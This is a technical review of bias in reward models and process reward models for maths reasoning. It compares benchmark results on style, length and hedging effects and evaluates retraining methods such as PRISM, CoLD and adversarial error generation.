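Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, most of them on 26 million curated preference pairs. The models' Hard scores range from 54.8 for the smallest to 93.5 for an experimental 8B version. The standard 8B version based on Llama scored 86.5, and the one based on Qwen3 scored 70.1.

The published scores combine all four subjects, so they don't show how much the models improved in maths. But if the subjects still have equal weight, the experimental model must have scored at least 74 on Hard maths, even if it was perfect on everything else. The earlier Skywork model scored 28.4.

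A rough calculation can split the improvement between better error detection and a weaker style preference. Suppose that correctness gives the right response an average lead of μ, that the more elaborate style adds b to whichever response has it, and that the remaining differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

Easy = Φ(μ + b), Normal = Φ(μ), Hard = Φ(μ − b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the values of μ and b that fit each model's Easy and Hard scores.

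| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (μ) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
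| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, experimental | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.75 | 0.23 |

The fit is decent, predicting every Normal score to within about 4 points. In the 2024 Skywork model, style outweighed correctness, which is why its Hard score fell below 50. In the standard Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, correctness outweighs style almost four to one. By this estimate, about three quarters of the improvement on Hard comes from better detection of errors (the larger μ) and the rest from the smaller b. The split is only approximate, because it pools four very different subjects and measures both effects relative to the leftover noise.

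SOLAR has a negative style effect, meaning it did better when the right answer had the plainer style. This is why its Hard score of 69.4 beat the 2024 Skywork model's by more than 20 points, even though SOLAR was worse at detecting errors. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't prove that a verifier judges substance well.

Reward models trained on older data still show the weakness of earlier models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on an earlier Skywork preference set. The model scored 87.6 on Easy, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard, much like the reward models of 2024.

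Overlap with the training data could explain some of the newer scores. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public benchmarks, including MATH, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered their training pairs from more than 40 public sources. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) names RM-Bench among the benchmarks for which AI-written data raise concerns about contamination. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), an updated version of the earlier Skywork training set left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with prompts from a different benchmark, RewardBench.

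For the new models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as 5 words, had a language model examine the matches, and found no genuine overlap. This makes direct copying unlikely, but word matching can miss a reworded problem. More than 99% of the training pairs also contain text written by language models, so the reward models may have adapted to the kind of writing GPT-4o produced for RM-Bench.

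Even so, overlap with RM-Bench alone does not explain the improvement well, because the same models also do well elsewhere. On the maths part of JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs with objectively correct answers, the standard Llama 8B model scored 89.3%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-4o as a judge.

### Right steps and wrong steps

ProcessBench, which supplied the solutions edited in PRM-BiasBench, contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems. For each one, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the verifier's accuracy on correct solutions and b is its accuracy on flawed ones. A verifier that accepts every solution has b = 0, so its F1 score is zero.

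Language models made the errors in ProcessBench on their own. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert specific faults into correct solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues collected. Some of the altered steps contradict an earlier step, apply a rule where it doesn't hold or leave out a necessary condition. Others are redundant or circular. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and labels every step, so it can measure how often a PRM accepts right steps and rejects wrong ones.

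*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tabulates both accuracies for five verifiers. The last column is the plain average of the two.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 63.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 58.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 63.1 |
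| GPT-4o, prompted as a critic | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 |

Qwen's PRM accepted more than two thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM, a generative verifier, made the opposite error and rejected almost half of the right ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that PRMs tend to give too much credit to plausible mistakes. This is true of four of the five verifiers, but not of GenPRM.

The average column has a useful meaning for a search. Draw one right step and one wrong step at random, and let a coin toss settle the order when the verifier gives both the same verdict. If a is now the share of right steps accepted and b the share of wrong steps rejected, the right step comes first with probability

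ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2

Qwen's PRM and GenPRM therefore both rank the correct step first about 63% of the time, even though one is lenient and the other strict.

Qwen's PRM gives the wrong step the better verdict in only about 3% of these pairs and accepts both steps in 66%. A real search would rank those accepted steps by their exact scores. The accuracies in the table don't include those scores, so they can't show how often smoother prose determines the ranking.

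PRMBench may be a slightly unfair test of PRMs designed only to detect mistakes, because just over a quarter of the steps it counts as wrong are redundant or circular, and a redundant step can be true. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, PRMs averaged 50.5 for redundancy and 60.0 across the four types of unsound step. But even if Qwen's PRM accepted every redundant and circular step, it would have rejected only about 42% of the other wrong steps.

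The same PRM looks much better on ProcessBench, with an F1 score of 73.5. To reach that score, it must have found the exact first error in at least 58% of the flawed solutions, even if it made no mistakes on the correct ones. PRMBench's planted errors may be harder to spot, since GPT-4o wrote some of them to look right. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. When Song and colleagues checked a tenth of PRMBench by hand, they judged just over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

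Step accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a PRM selects solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions from the reasoning model QwQ. Their average accuracies on two sets of maths problems ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, and their order had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven, but it chose right answers slightly more often than Qwen's PRM, at 74.3% against 73.4%. Chance could easily change the order when the differences are this small. Still, PRMs with very different step accuracy can get nearly the same best-of-8 results.

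### Reasoning outside mathematics

Developers train most open PRMs on mathematics alone. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the ProcessBench task to science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine fields from physics to analogical reasoning. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, and annotators marked the first wrong step in each. The table shows F1 scores on both benchmarks and two kinds of failure on the flawed LSR-Ben solutions.

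| Verifier | Maths (F1) | Science and logic (F1) | Missed the first error (%) | Flagged an earlier, correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 16.6 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 | 41.2 | 34.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 | 54.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.7 | 50.1 | 18.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.8 | 24.4 | 24.3 |

All five did worse outside maths, but the scores of the two PRMs trained only on maths fell the most. VersaPRM, whose training data also cover other subjects, scores far below Qwen's 72B PRM in maths but nearly matches it in science and logic, with about a ninth of the parameters.

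The PRMs mostly failed by missing errors. On average, the four best PRMs missed the first error in 53% of flawed solutions and flagged a correct step before it in 23%. The four best prompted language models missed the first error in 27% and flagged a correct step before it in 29%. GPT-5.5 flagged correct steps especially often. The language models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5's F1 score from 50.1 to 58.9 and Gemini's from 63.8 to 64.4.

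A lack of knowledge and unfamiliar subject matter seem to explain more of the drop outside maths than wordy arguments do. The four PRMs were worst at errors of outside knowledge, such as a false fact about biology, and missed 67% of them. They missed 55% of computational errors and 51% of logical ones, which doesn't support Ma and colleagues' suspicion that reward models struggle with logic in ordinary language.

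LSR-Ben doesn't vary the style of its solutions, so it can't show whether good prose helped any of the missed errors to pass.

### Confident and familiar wording

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for style preferences that remain in strong reward models. They tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, an 8B model from the research institute Ai2, and an older DeBERTa-based model.

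Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Hedged answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and direct answers began with "The answer is". All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, although expressing doubt is more appropriate when the answer is wrong. The content of the answers stayed the same, so this is an effect of style, and it can cause a model to rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

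They also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For a language model m and a response y to a prompt x, they computed the average log-probability per byte,

s(m) = log P(y | x) / number of bytes in y

which is higher for text that m finds more predictable. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over nine other language models. The result measures how much more typical the text is of m than of the others. Across 4,800 responses, its rank correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 in size, ignoring the sign, and reached between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language models. Squaring these figures suggests that familiarity accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

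Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a text smooth and predictable to every language model, so these correlations are limited evidence about fluency. What remains is closer to the turns of phrase that mark text as Llama's or Qwen's. Some of the correlations are also negative, which means the reward model gives lower scores to a familiar style.

Likelihood bias would be a more direct cause of the problem. A judge with this bias gives text a higher score because the text is probable under the judge's own language model. This would favour fluent, conventional solutions over terse or unusual proofs. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models used as judges favour their own generations. Likelihood bias could produce this preference, but so could a judge repeating its own errors. It may accept its own wrong solution because it makes the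 same mistake when checking it.

Fein and colleagues' measure can't isolate likelihood bias, because it compares responses to many different prompts and doesn't hold correctness fixed. Answers on easy topics might be more predictable to a language model and also deserve higher rewards, which would produce a correlation even if style had no effect on the reward model's scores. To isolate the bias, researchers would need pairs of equally correct solutions that differ in the probability the judge assigns them.

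### Longer text can raise or lower a score

Fein and colleagues did hold correctness fixed when they tested the effect of length. They collected right solutions to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and wrong ones, averaging 184. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pad the right solutions to an average of 477 words, and measured how often each reward model still ranked the right solution above the unpadded wrong one.

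The DeBERTa model scored at chance on the original solutions and did much better when the right ones were longer, so it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models did worse with the padded solutions, ranking some short wrong solutions above long right ones, which is the reverse of the failure in the title. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Part of the drop may also come from errors in the padding, since a small model that nearly triples the length of a solution will sometimes introduce a mistake.

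Ordinary solutions to the same problem usually differ less in length, so the length bias matters less for selection. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates padded from unpadded solutions, and removed it before the model computed the final score. With 64 candidate solutions per grade-school problem, this cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but best-of-N accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

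Prompted language models can also judge long text too harshly. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound and compared the results with the human labels. For steps of more than 200 characters, its acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points below the human rate. The gap was similar in the last fifth of a solution, where GPT-5-mini accepted 59.9% of steps and the human labellers accepted 92.1%. In the first fifth, it accepted slightly more steps than they did.

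Because the comparison uses human labels, it rules out the simplest explanation, that long steps really are worse, but it doesn't show that length causes the harsh verdicts. Later steps tend to be longer, but they also follow more text and include more of the calculation and checking steps that GPT-5-mini also under-rated, so the cause could be length, the amount of preceding text, or the type of step. Edit experiments avoid this problem.

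A similar uncertainty affects one of Song and colleagues' results. They found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B caught late errors more often than early ones. The earlier steps may have given these PRMs more to compare with. But the PRMs would also catch more late errors if they rejected more late steps in general, right or wrong, and this analysis covered only the wrong ones.

Uneven strictness can harm a search more than uniform strictness. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the candidates, but a verifier that is harsh only on long or late steps pushes the search toward short solutions. Murugaboopathy and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini by telling it in the prompt how its verdicts had erred. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, mostly because it became more lenient on a set of steps that were nearly all sound. On a sample with equal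 numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so the correction hardly improved its ability to tell them apart.

The same reward model can favour longer answers in one test and penalise them in another. With the Llama 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, detailed and formatted answers had a modest advantage over plainer ones on RM-Bench, and length correlated positively with reward (0.267) on the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2. But on padded maths solutions, Fein and colleagues list it among the models that penalise length.

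These results don't necessarily conflict, because the extra text differs between tests. On RM-Bench, a detailed answer contains working that the summary leaves out. On RewardBench 2, longer responses may score higher because they are more complete. The padding in the maths test only adds words to a complete solution, so a preference for useful detail should not raise its score. Zheng and colleagues' unnamed PRM still gave expanded steps higher scores, so verifiers also differ in how they treat extra words. A fixed length penalty would have helped the DeBERTa model but would push the newer reward models further toward short wrong answers.

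## Training studies: where the bias comes from and what retraining removes

Benchmarks measure how often verifiers go wrong. In training studies, researchers look for the causes by changing the labels, the loss or the mix of examples and then testing the retrained verifier. They have blamed too many "correct" labels, labels that credit a faulty step when the final answer is right, reliance on length as a shortcut, too few hard errors in the training data, and preference data in which the better-presented answer tends to win.

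A better score after retraining doesn't prove that the suspected cause was the real one, because retraining can reduce a bias without addressing what caused it. Most of these studies also change several things at once, so their most useful results are the comparisons that change only one.

### Too many "correct" labels

Agrawal and colleagues report that 73.1% of steps in the human-labelled set PRM800K carry a "correct" label, but only 14.2% of full solutions are correct. The figures differ so much because a single wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being right, a six-step solution would be right throughout only 15% of the time.

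Developers usually train PRMs with cross-entropy, a loss that treats each step separately. For a step with score r and label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the loss is

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

If a PRM can't tell the steps in a group apart, it minimizes its average loss by giving every step a score equal to the share of the group labeled "correct". A PRM that could detect no errors would therefore learn to score every step in PRM800K at 0.731, the share labeled "correct" in that dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would accept them all.

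A PRM that detects some errors starts from the same default. If it has learned its task well, the gap between a step's "correct" and "incorrect" logits is

log(π / (1 − π)) + log(p₊ / p₋)

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances of seeing such a step among right and wrong steps. With π at 0.731, the first term is 1.0. A suspicious feature must then be at least 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones before the score drops below 0.5.

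The imbalance explains why a PRM might accept too many wrong steps, but not why it would rank a wrong step above a right one. It adds the same 1.0 to both logit gaps, so their order doesn't change. To affect the order, it would have to make the PRM worse at recognising errors, perhaps by giving it too few to learn from. Agrawal and colleagues suspect a similar effect, in which cross-entropy on skewed, noisy labels leads PRMs to reward fluency and local plausibility more than correctness.

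### Training on pairs of steps

Their remedy, PRISM, compares a right step with a wrong one that follows the same text. Its contrastive loss has the same form as the usual loss for preferred and rejected responses:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are now the scores of the right and wrong steps. The PRM therefore gains nothing by scoring every step highly.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps of a solution as wrong next steps. In the pens problem, "4 × 4 = 16" is true, but it would count as wrong immediately after the question because the solution has not yet split the twelve pens into four groups of three. These hard negatives brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

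The hard negatives teach a PRM about the order of steps, which is not the same as their correctness. Terse solutions often skip steps, so a PRM that has learned to reject steps for coming too early might also mark down short, correct solutions and become more likely to rank fluent but flawed reasoning above them.

PRISM also uses a curriculum that presents easy pairs before hard ones, starting with pairs whose margin r⁺ − r⁻ is above 0.5 and ending with those between 0.1 and 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs with a negative margin as too hard to learn from reliably, so the training leaves out the pairs in which the PRM ranks a wrong step above a right one. About 132,000 pairs remained.

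The table shows error rates on PRMBench after further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Right steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| PRISM (contrastive loss, 132,000 pairs, curriculum) | 47.1 | 12.7 |

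The cross-entropy row is the best test of whether label imbalance causes the bias. Each pair contains one right step and one wrong step, so this training removed the imbalance but kept the usual loss. False positives fell by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 22.2 for PRISM. Balanced labels alone evidently don't remove the bias, although a short round of further training may not undo what the PRM learned first. Training two PRMs from scratch, one on balanced and one on skewed labels, would be a fairer test.

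PRM800K's imbalance also can't be the direct cause of the original 69.3%, because this PRM wasn't trained on PRM800K. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the PRM on solutions that language models had written and labelled, and those labels may be skewed too.

Much of PRISM's improvement could come from scoring all steps lower, whether right or wrong. If the scores of right and wrong steps are normally distributed with the same spread, the error rates imply that the two averages are 1.21 standard deviations apart for both the original PRM and PRISM. Raising the original PRM's cut-off until it rejected 12.7% of right steps, as PRISM does, would then have reduced its false positive rate to about 47%, the same as PRISM's. But real scores may not follow this pattern, and Agrawal and colleagues' plot of both error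 rates at many cut-offs shows PRISM ahead.

Results on ProcessBench also look more like a trade-off than an improvement. On its MATH problems, the retrained PRM found the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted only 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. Its F1 score barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0. PRMBench may overstate PRISM's gains because GPT-4o made the benchmark's flawed solutions by altering ones from PRM800K, which also supplied PRISM's training pairs. That overlap can't fully explain the gains, though, because the PRM trained on the same pairs with cross-entropy improved much less.

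Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 22% for beam search and up to 33% for best-of-N, with especially large gains when a Llama model wrote the solutions instead of a Qwen model. Although a uniform drop in scores wouldn't change which solution ranks first, these gains may not reflect better ranking, because the searches chose the answer with the highest total score over all the solutions that reached it. When nearly every solution scores close to 1, that is almost a majority vote. Spreading the scores out gives the verifier more influence even if the order of the solutions stays the same.

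When used as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PRISM raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%. It made little difference on MATH (14.2% to 15.8%) and slightly lowered accuracy on two other problem sets. Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra false negatives because, by their analysis, false positives cap best-of-N accuracy while false negatives only slow the search.

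### Credit for steps that end well

Labels from sampled completions could make a PRM lenient more directly. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and labeled the step "correct" if at least one reached the right answer. If each continuation from a faulty step has a 10% chance of recovering, the step gets a "correct" label with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The same method would label a correct step "wrong" 43% of the time on a problem so hard that only 10% of continuations from that step succeed.

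To test these labels, they trained PRMs on step labels from three sources.

| Source of the labels | Solutions | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The first two PRMs were trained on the same solutions, so the 6.4-point difference between them on ProcessBench must come from the labels. The third was also trained on different solutions, which makes its lead harder to interpret.

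The three sources rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 accuracy, though only a point separates them and all three did worse than a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM that rejects it gets no credit and may pick something worse.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind, and they provide the most direct test of the proposed cause. Zhang and colleagues compared two PRMs they had built from the same 7B model. Averaged over four problem sets, the one trained on completion labels from the Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of cases, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. A PRM that learned to credit steps by how they turn out should fail this way. The two training sets differ in other respects, but a gap this wide is hard to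 explain without the difference in labels.

Some process reward models (PRMs) behave like outcome reward models. For four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork's 7B model, the final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the line that states the answer determines the whole score in those cases.

Completion labels don't always make a PRM lenient. On Omni-MATH, the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95.0% of correct solutions, while one trained on Zhang and colleagues' own completion labels accepted only 54.4%. Both found few errors (4.0% and 12.1%). The second PRM may have learned from too many correct steps labeled wrong, since continuations often fail on hard problems even after a correct step.

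Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct, and performance on both tests got worse as the requirement rose. This suggests that lucky continuations were not the only problem. A stricter rule labels fewer faulty steps as correct, but it also labels more correct steps on hard problems as wrong, and the second effect seems to have mattered more.

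Consensus filtering worked better. It keeps a solution only when the sampled completions and the language-model judge agree on where the first error is, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on the completion labels. The filter therefore reduces the training data needed, but this comparison doesn't show that the completions add information beyond the judge's labels.

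Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B came from a larger version of this process. It located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers and beat a majority vote in best-of-8 selection, 67.6% to 66.2%. But it also accepted 69.3% of wrong steps on PRMBench, so filtering out doubtful completion labels did not make it strict. The filter may even have made it more lenient, because two imperfect methods agree most easily on obvious errors, and subtle ones would tend to disappear from the training data.

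### Length as a shortcut

Zheng and colleagues attribute the bias to step length. They draw a causal graph of what might influence a PRM's score. In it, the text of a step determines both its correctness and its length, and both affect the score. A good verifier would score a step only on its correctness. The graph also includes fluency, as one of several "noise" factors that they judge comparatively minor.

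Their method, CoLD, tries to remove the path through length in three ways:

1. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the score of each step.
2. A bias estimator, a second and much smaller language model, tries to predict how much of the score comes from wordiness. It reads a scrambled version of the step, in which random noise has changed the tokens but not their number, so that it has to rely on length more than meaning.
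3. Joint training updates the PRM and the estimator together. One term in the loss pushes the correlation between the PRM's scores and step length toward zero, and another makes the estimator's output correlate with length as strongly as possible. A third term, cross-entropy on the product of the two outputs, keeps them tied to the correctness labels.

The final score of a step is

r × s − c × s − α × ℓ

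where r is the PRM's score, s the estimator's output (between 0 and 1), ℓ the length in tokens, and c and α are constants.

Zheng and colleagues tested several versions of the verifier on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For each problem, every version chose among 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Half of the solutions were lengthened copies of the other half.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | Average length chosen (tokens) |
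|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8 | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 |
| Penalty and estimator, PRM unchanged | 48.0 | 370 |
| Joint training, no penalty | 48.2 | 495 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2 | 313 |

The full method raised accuracy by 4.4 points, or 22 problems, and cut the average length by 44%. It would be natural to conclude that length bias had been costing the PRM those 22 problems, but the rows in between suggest otherwise. The plain penalty and joint training without a penalty both chose solutions of about 495 tokens, yet the first solved no more problems than the original PRM and the second solved 17 more. Shorter choices therefore can't explain most of the gain. (The joint-training figure comes from a separate table that gives the plain penalty 43.2% instead of 44.8%, so small differences deserve little weight.)

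Joint training may simply have made the PRM better at judging correctness. CoLD's PRM scores 60.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K from a very similar starting model. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, which has little to do with choosing between long and short versions of it, so better error detection could account for much of the gain on MATH500. But the two teams trained their models separately, so other differences between them may matter too.

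The formula, which can be written as s × (r − c) − α × ℓ, also makes the effect of length depend on the PRM's score r, rather than just subtracting a length bonus. Suppose s rises with length. With c at 1.1, the best setting for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, r − c is always negative, so longer steps lose points. If s rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a step with r = 0.9 loses 0.04 and one with r = 0.2 loses 0.18, so the correction mostly lowers the scores of steps that the PRM already rated poorly. With c at 0.7, the best setting for solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the first step gains 0.04, and extra length raises the score of any step that the PRM rates above 0.7.

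The gains varied with the model that wrote the solutions. On MATH500, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points with MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 1.0 with MuggleMath-13B, although the chosen solutions still got shorter. Accuracy rose more with two newer models, from 85.2% to 90.4% with Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Using the penalty and the estimator with other PRMs without retraining them usually helped a little, but it lowered EurusPRM's accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral's solutions from 43.2% to 42.0%.

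Too strong a length penalty lowers accuracy. Zheng and colleagues got their best result with α at 0.0001, which subtracts 0.01 from the score of a 100-token step. With α at 0.1, the same step loses 10 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking depends almost entirely on length. Accuracy fell to 38.8%, well below that of the original PRM.

CoLD makes a PRM choose shorter solutions and give original and lengthened steps much more similar scores. This is good evidence that retraining can remove a length bias, but weak evidence that the bias caused the PRM's wrong choices, because the plain penalty shortened the solutions without increasing the number of problems solved. A lengthened copy also has the same final answer as its original, so choosing the shorter of the two can't change the accuracy.

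### Errors written to fool the verifier

A PRM may accept fluent errors because its training data contain mostly clumsy ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) addresses this by training a second model to write errors that the PRM misses. In this method, called APRM, the error writer alters a correct step from a reference solution to a MATH problem, and the PRM judges the result. The error writer earns 1 point for a wrong step that the PRM accepts and 0 for one that the PRM catches, and it loses a point if the step is still correct. The PRM earns a point for a right verdict and loses one for a wrong verdict. Training alternates between the two models, so the errors get harder to catch as the PRM improves.

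One problem shows how the errors change during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles, and if it is even, every even number halves. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the error writer miscounted the odd faces. By step 3,000 it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average of the two, 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. Like the fluent pen solution, this one has mostly sound calculations and one bad idea.

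APRM checks whether an altered step is wrong by using a set of rules to compare it with the reference step. These rules test, for example, whether the two expressions are algebraically equivalent and whether they give the same values. Other rules keep the altered step close to the original in wording and between half and twice its length, so length alone does little to help the PRM spot the error.

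Juneja and colleagues used the trained PRM to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest other trained PRM, ReST-MCTS, but some of their printed averages don't match the individual scores. If the five benchmarks are weighted equally, the average gain is 2.3 points, ranging from 1.8 to 2.9 across the four models.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard errors. ReST-MCTS gets its step labels from whether solutions reach the right answer, while APRM gets them by comparison with a reference solution, which gives no credit for recovering from an error by luck. Cleaner labels could therefore explain part of the gain.

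A PRM trained on hard negatives without the contest scored 3.3 points below APRM with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 points below it with Gemma-3-27B, so errors aimed at the PRM's current weaknesses seem to help more than errors that are merely hard. Juneja and colleagues also found that a larger error writer helped more than a larger PRM, as we would expect if a shortage of good errors were holding the PRM back.

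The trained PRM caught several errors in fluent text, including a missed conversion from centimetres to metres in a chemistry problem. It still accepted solutions that apply a theorem where its conditions don't hold, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate in sign from one term to the next. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the 8B model that writes the errors rarely produces mistakes of this kind. APRM can train the PRM only on errors that this model can write.

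### Better labels for preferences

The source of style bias is more obvious in reward models trained on preferences between whole responses. *Patterning in Practice* cites an earlier count in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Longer responses may often be better, but reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward.

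Skywork-Reward-V2, whose smaller style effect and better error detection showed up on RM-Bench, came from a large effort to clean such data. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. They did this in two stages:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, and a reward model trained on the data so far was tested against their labels. Wherever it erred, the system found similar unchecked pairs, and language models labelled them with human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, this had produced about a million pairs.
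2. For the remaining millions, the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs decided which labels to trust. Language models relabelled pairs on which the best reward model disagreed with the original label.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In tests of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

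The way annotators checked the pairs affected the results. In a separate comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from annotators who followed the full protocol, which included search engines, running code and help from language models, raised it to 74.2. People who judge by reading alone may miss the same well-written errors as a reward model does, and then pass their mistakes on to it. The result fits that explanation, but the scores are averages over several benchmarks and don't show whether the extra checking reduced style bias.

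The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the training data for an experimental 8B model. The model's Hard score on RM-Bench rose by 7 points and its Easy score by 0.6. Reversing the labels would have this effect if the original labels had often rewarded presentation over substance. However, the Easy score was already 97.0, so it had little room to rise, and the style of the discarded pairs is unknown.

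### Reweighting the same data

*Patterning in Practice* keeps every preference pair and its label, and changes only how much each pair counts in training the reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. This makes it the cleanest test of whether the mix of data controls the bias.

The method has to estimate how each training pair affects the bias without retraining the model thousands of times. It samples many slightly different versions of the trained model and looks at which losses rise and fall together. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair is

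χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that pair and L the average loss over all the training data. Suppose the versions that fit a certain pair unusually well also do better on the Hard level. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The next step is to set a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and solve for the weights that should achieve it. The target loss on Easy is higher because a model that relies on style does too well there. Finally, the reward model trains again from scratch with the new weights.

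The table includes estimates of μ, the advantage a response gets from being correct, and b, the advantage it gets from a more elaborate style, using the same rough calculation as for the other RM-Bench results. The second version of the method sets separate targets for five kinds of prompt at each of the three levels.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (μ) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
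| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
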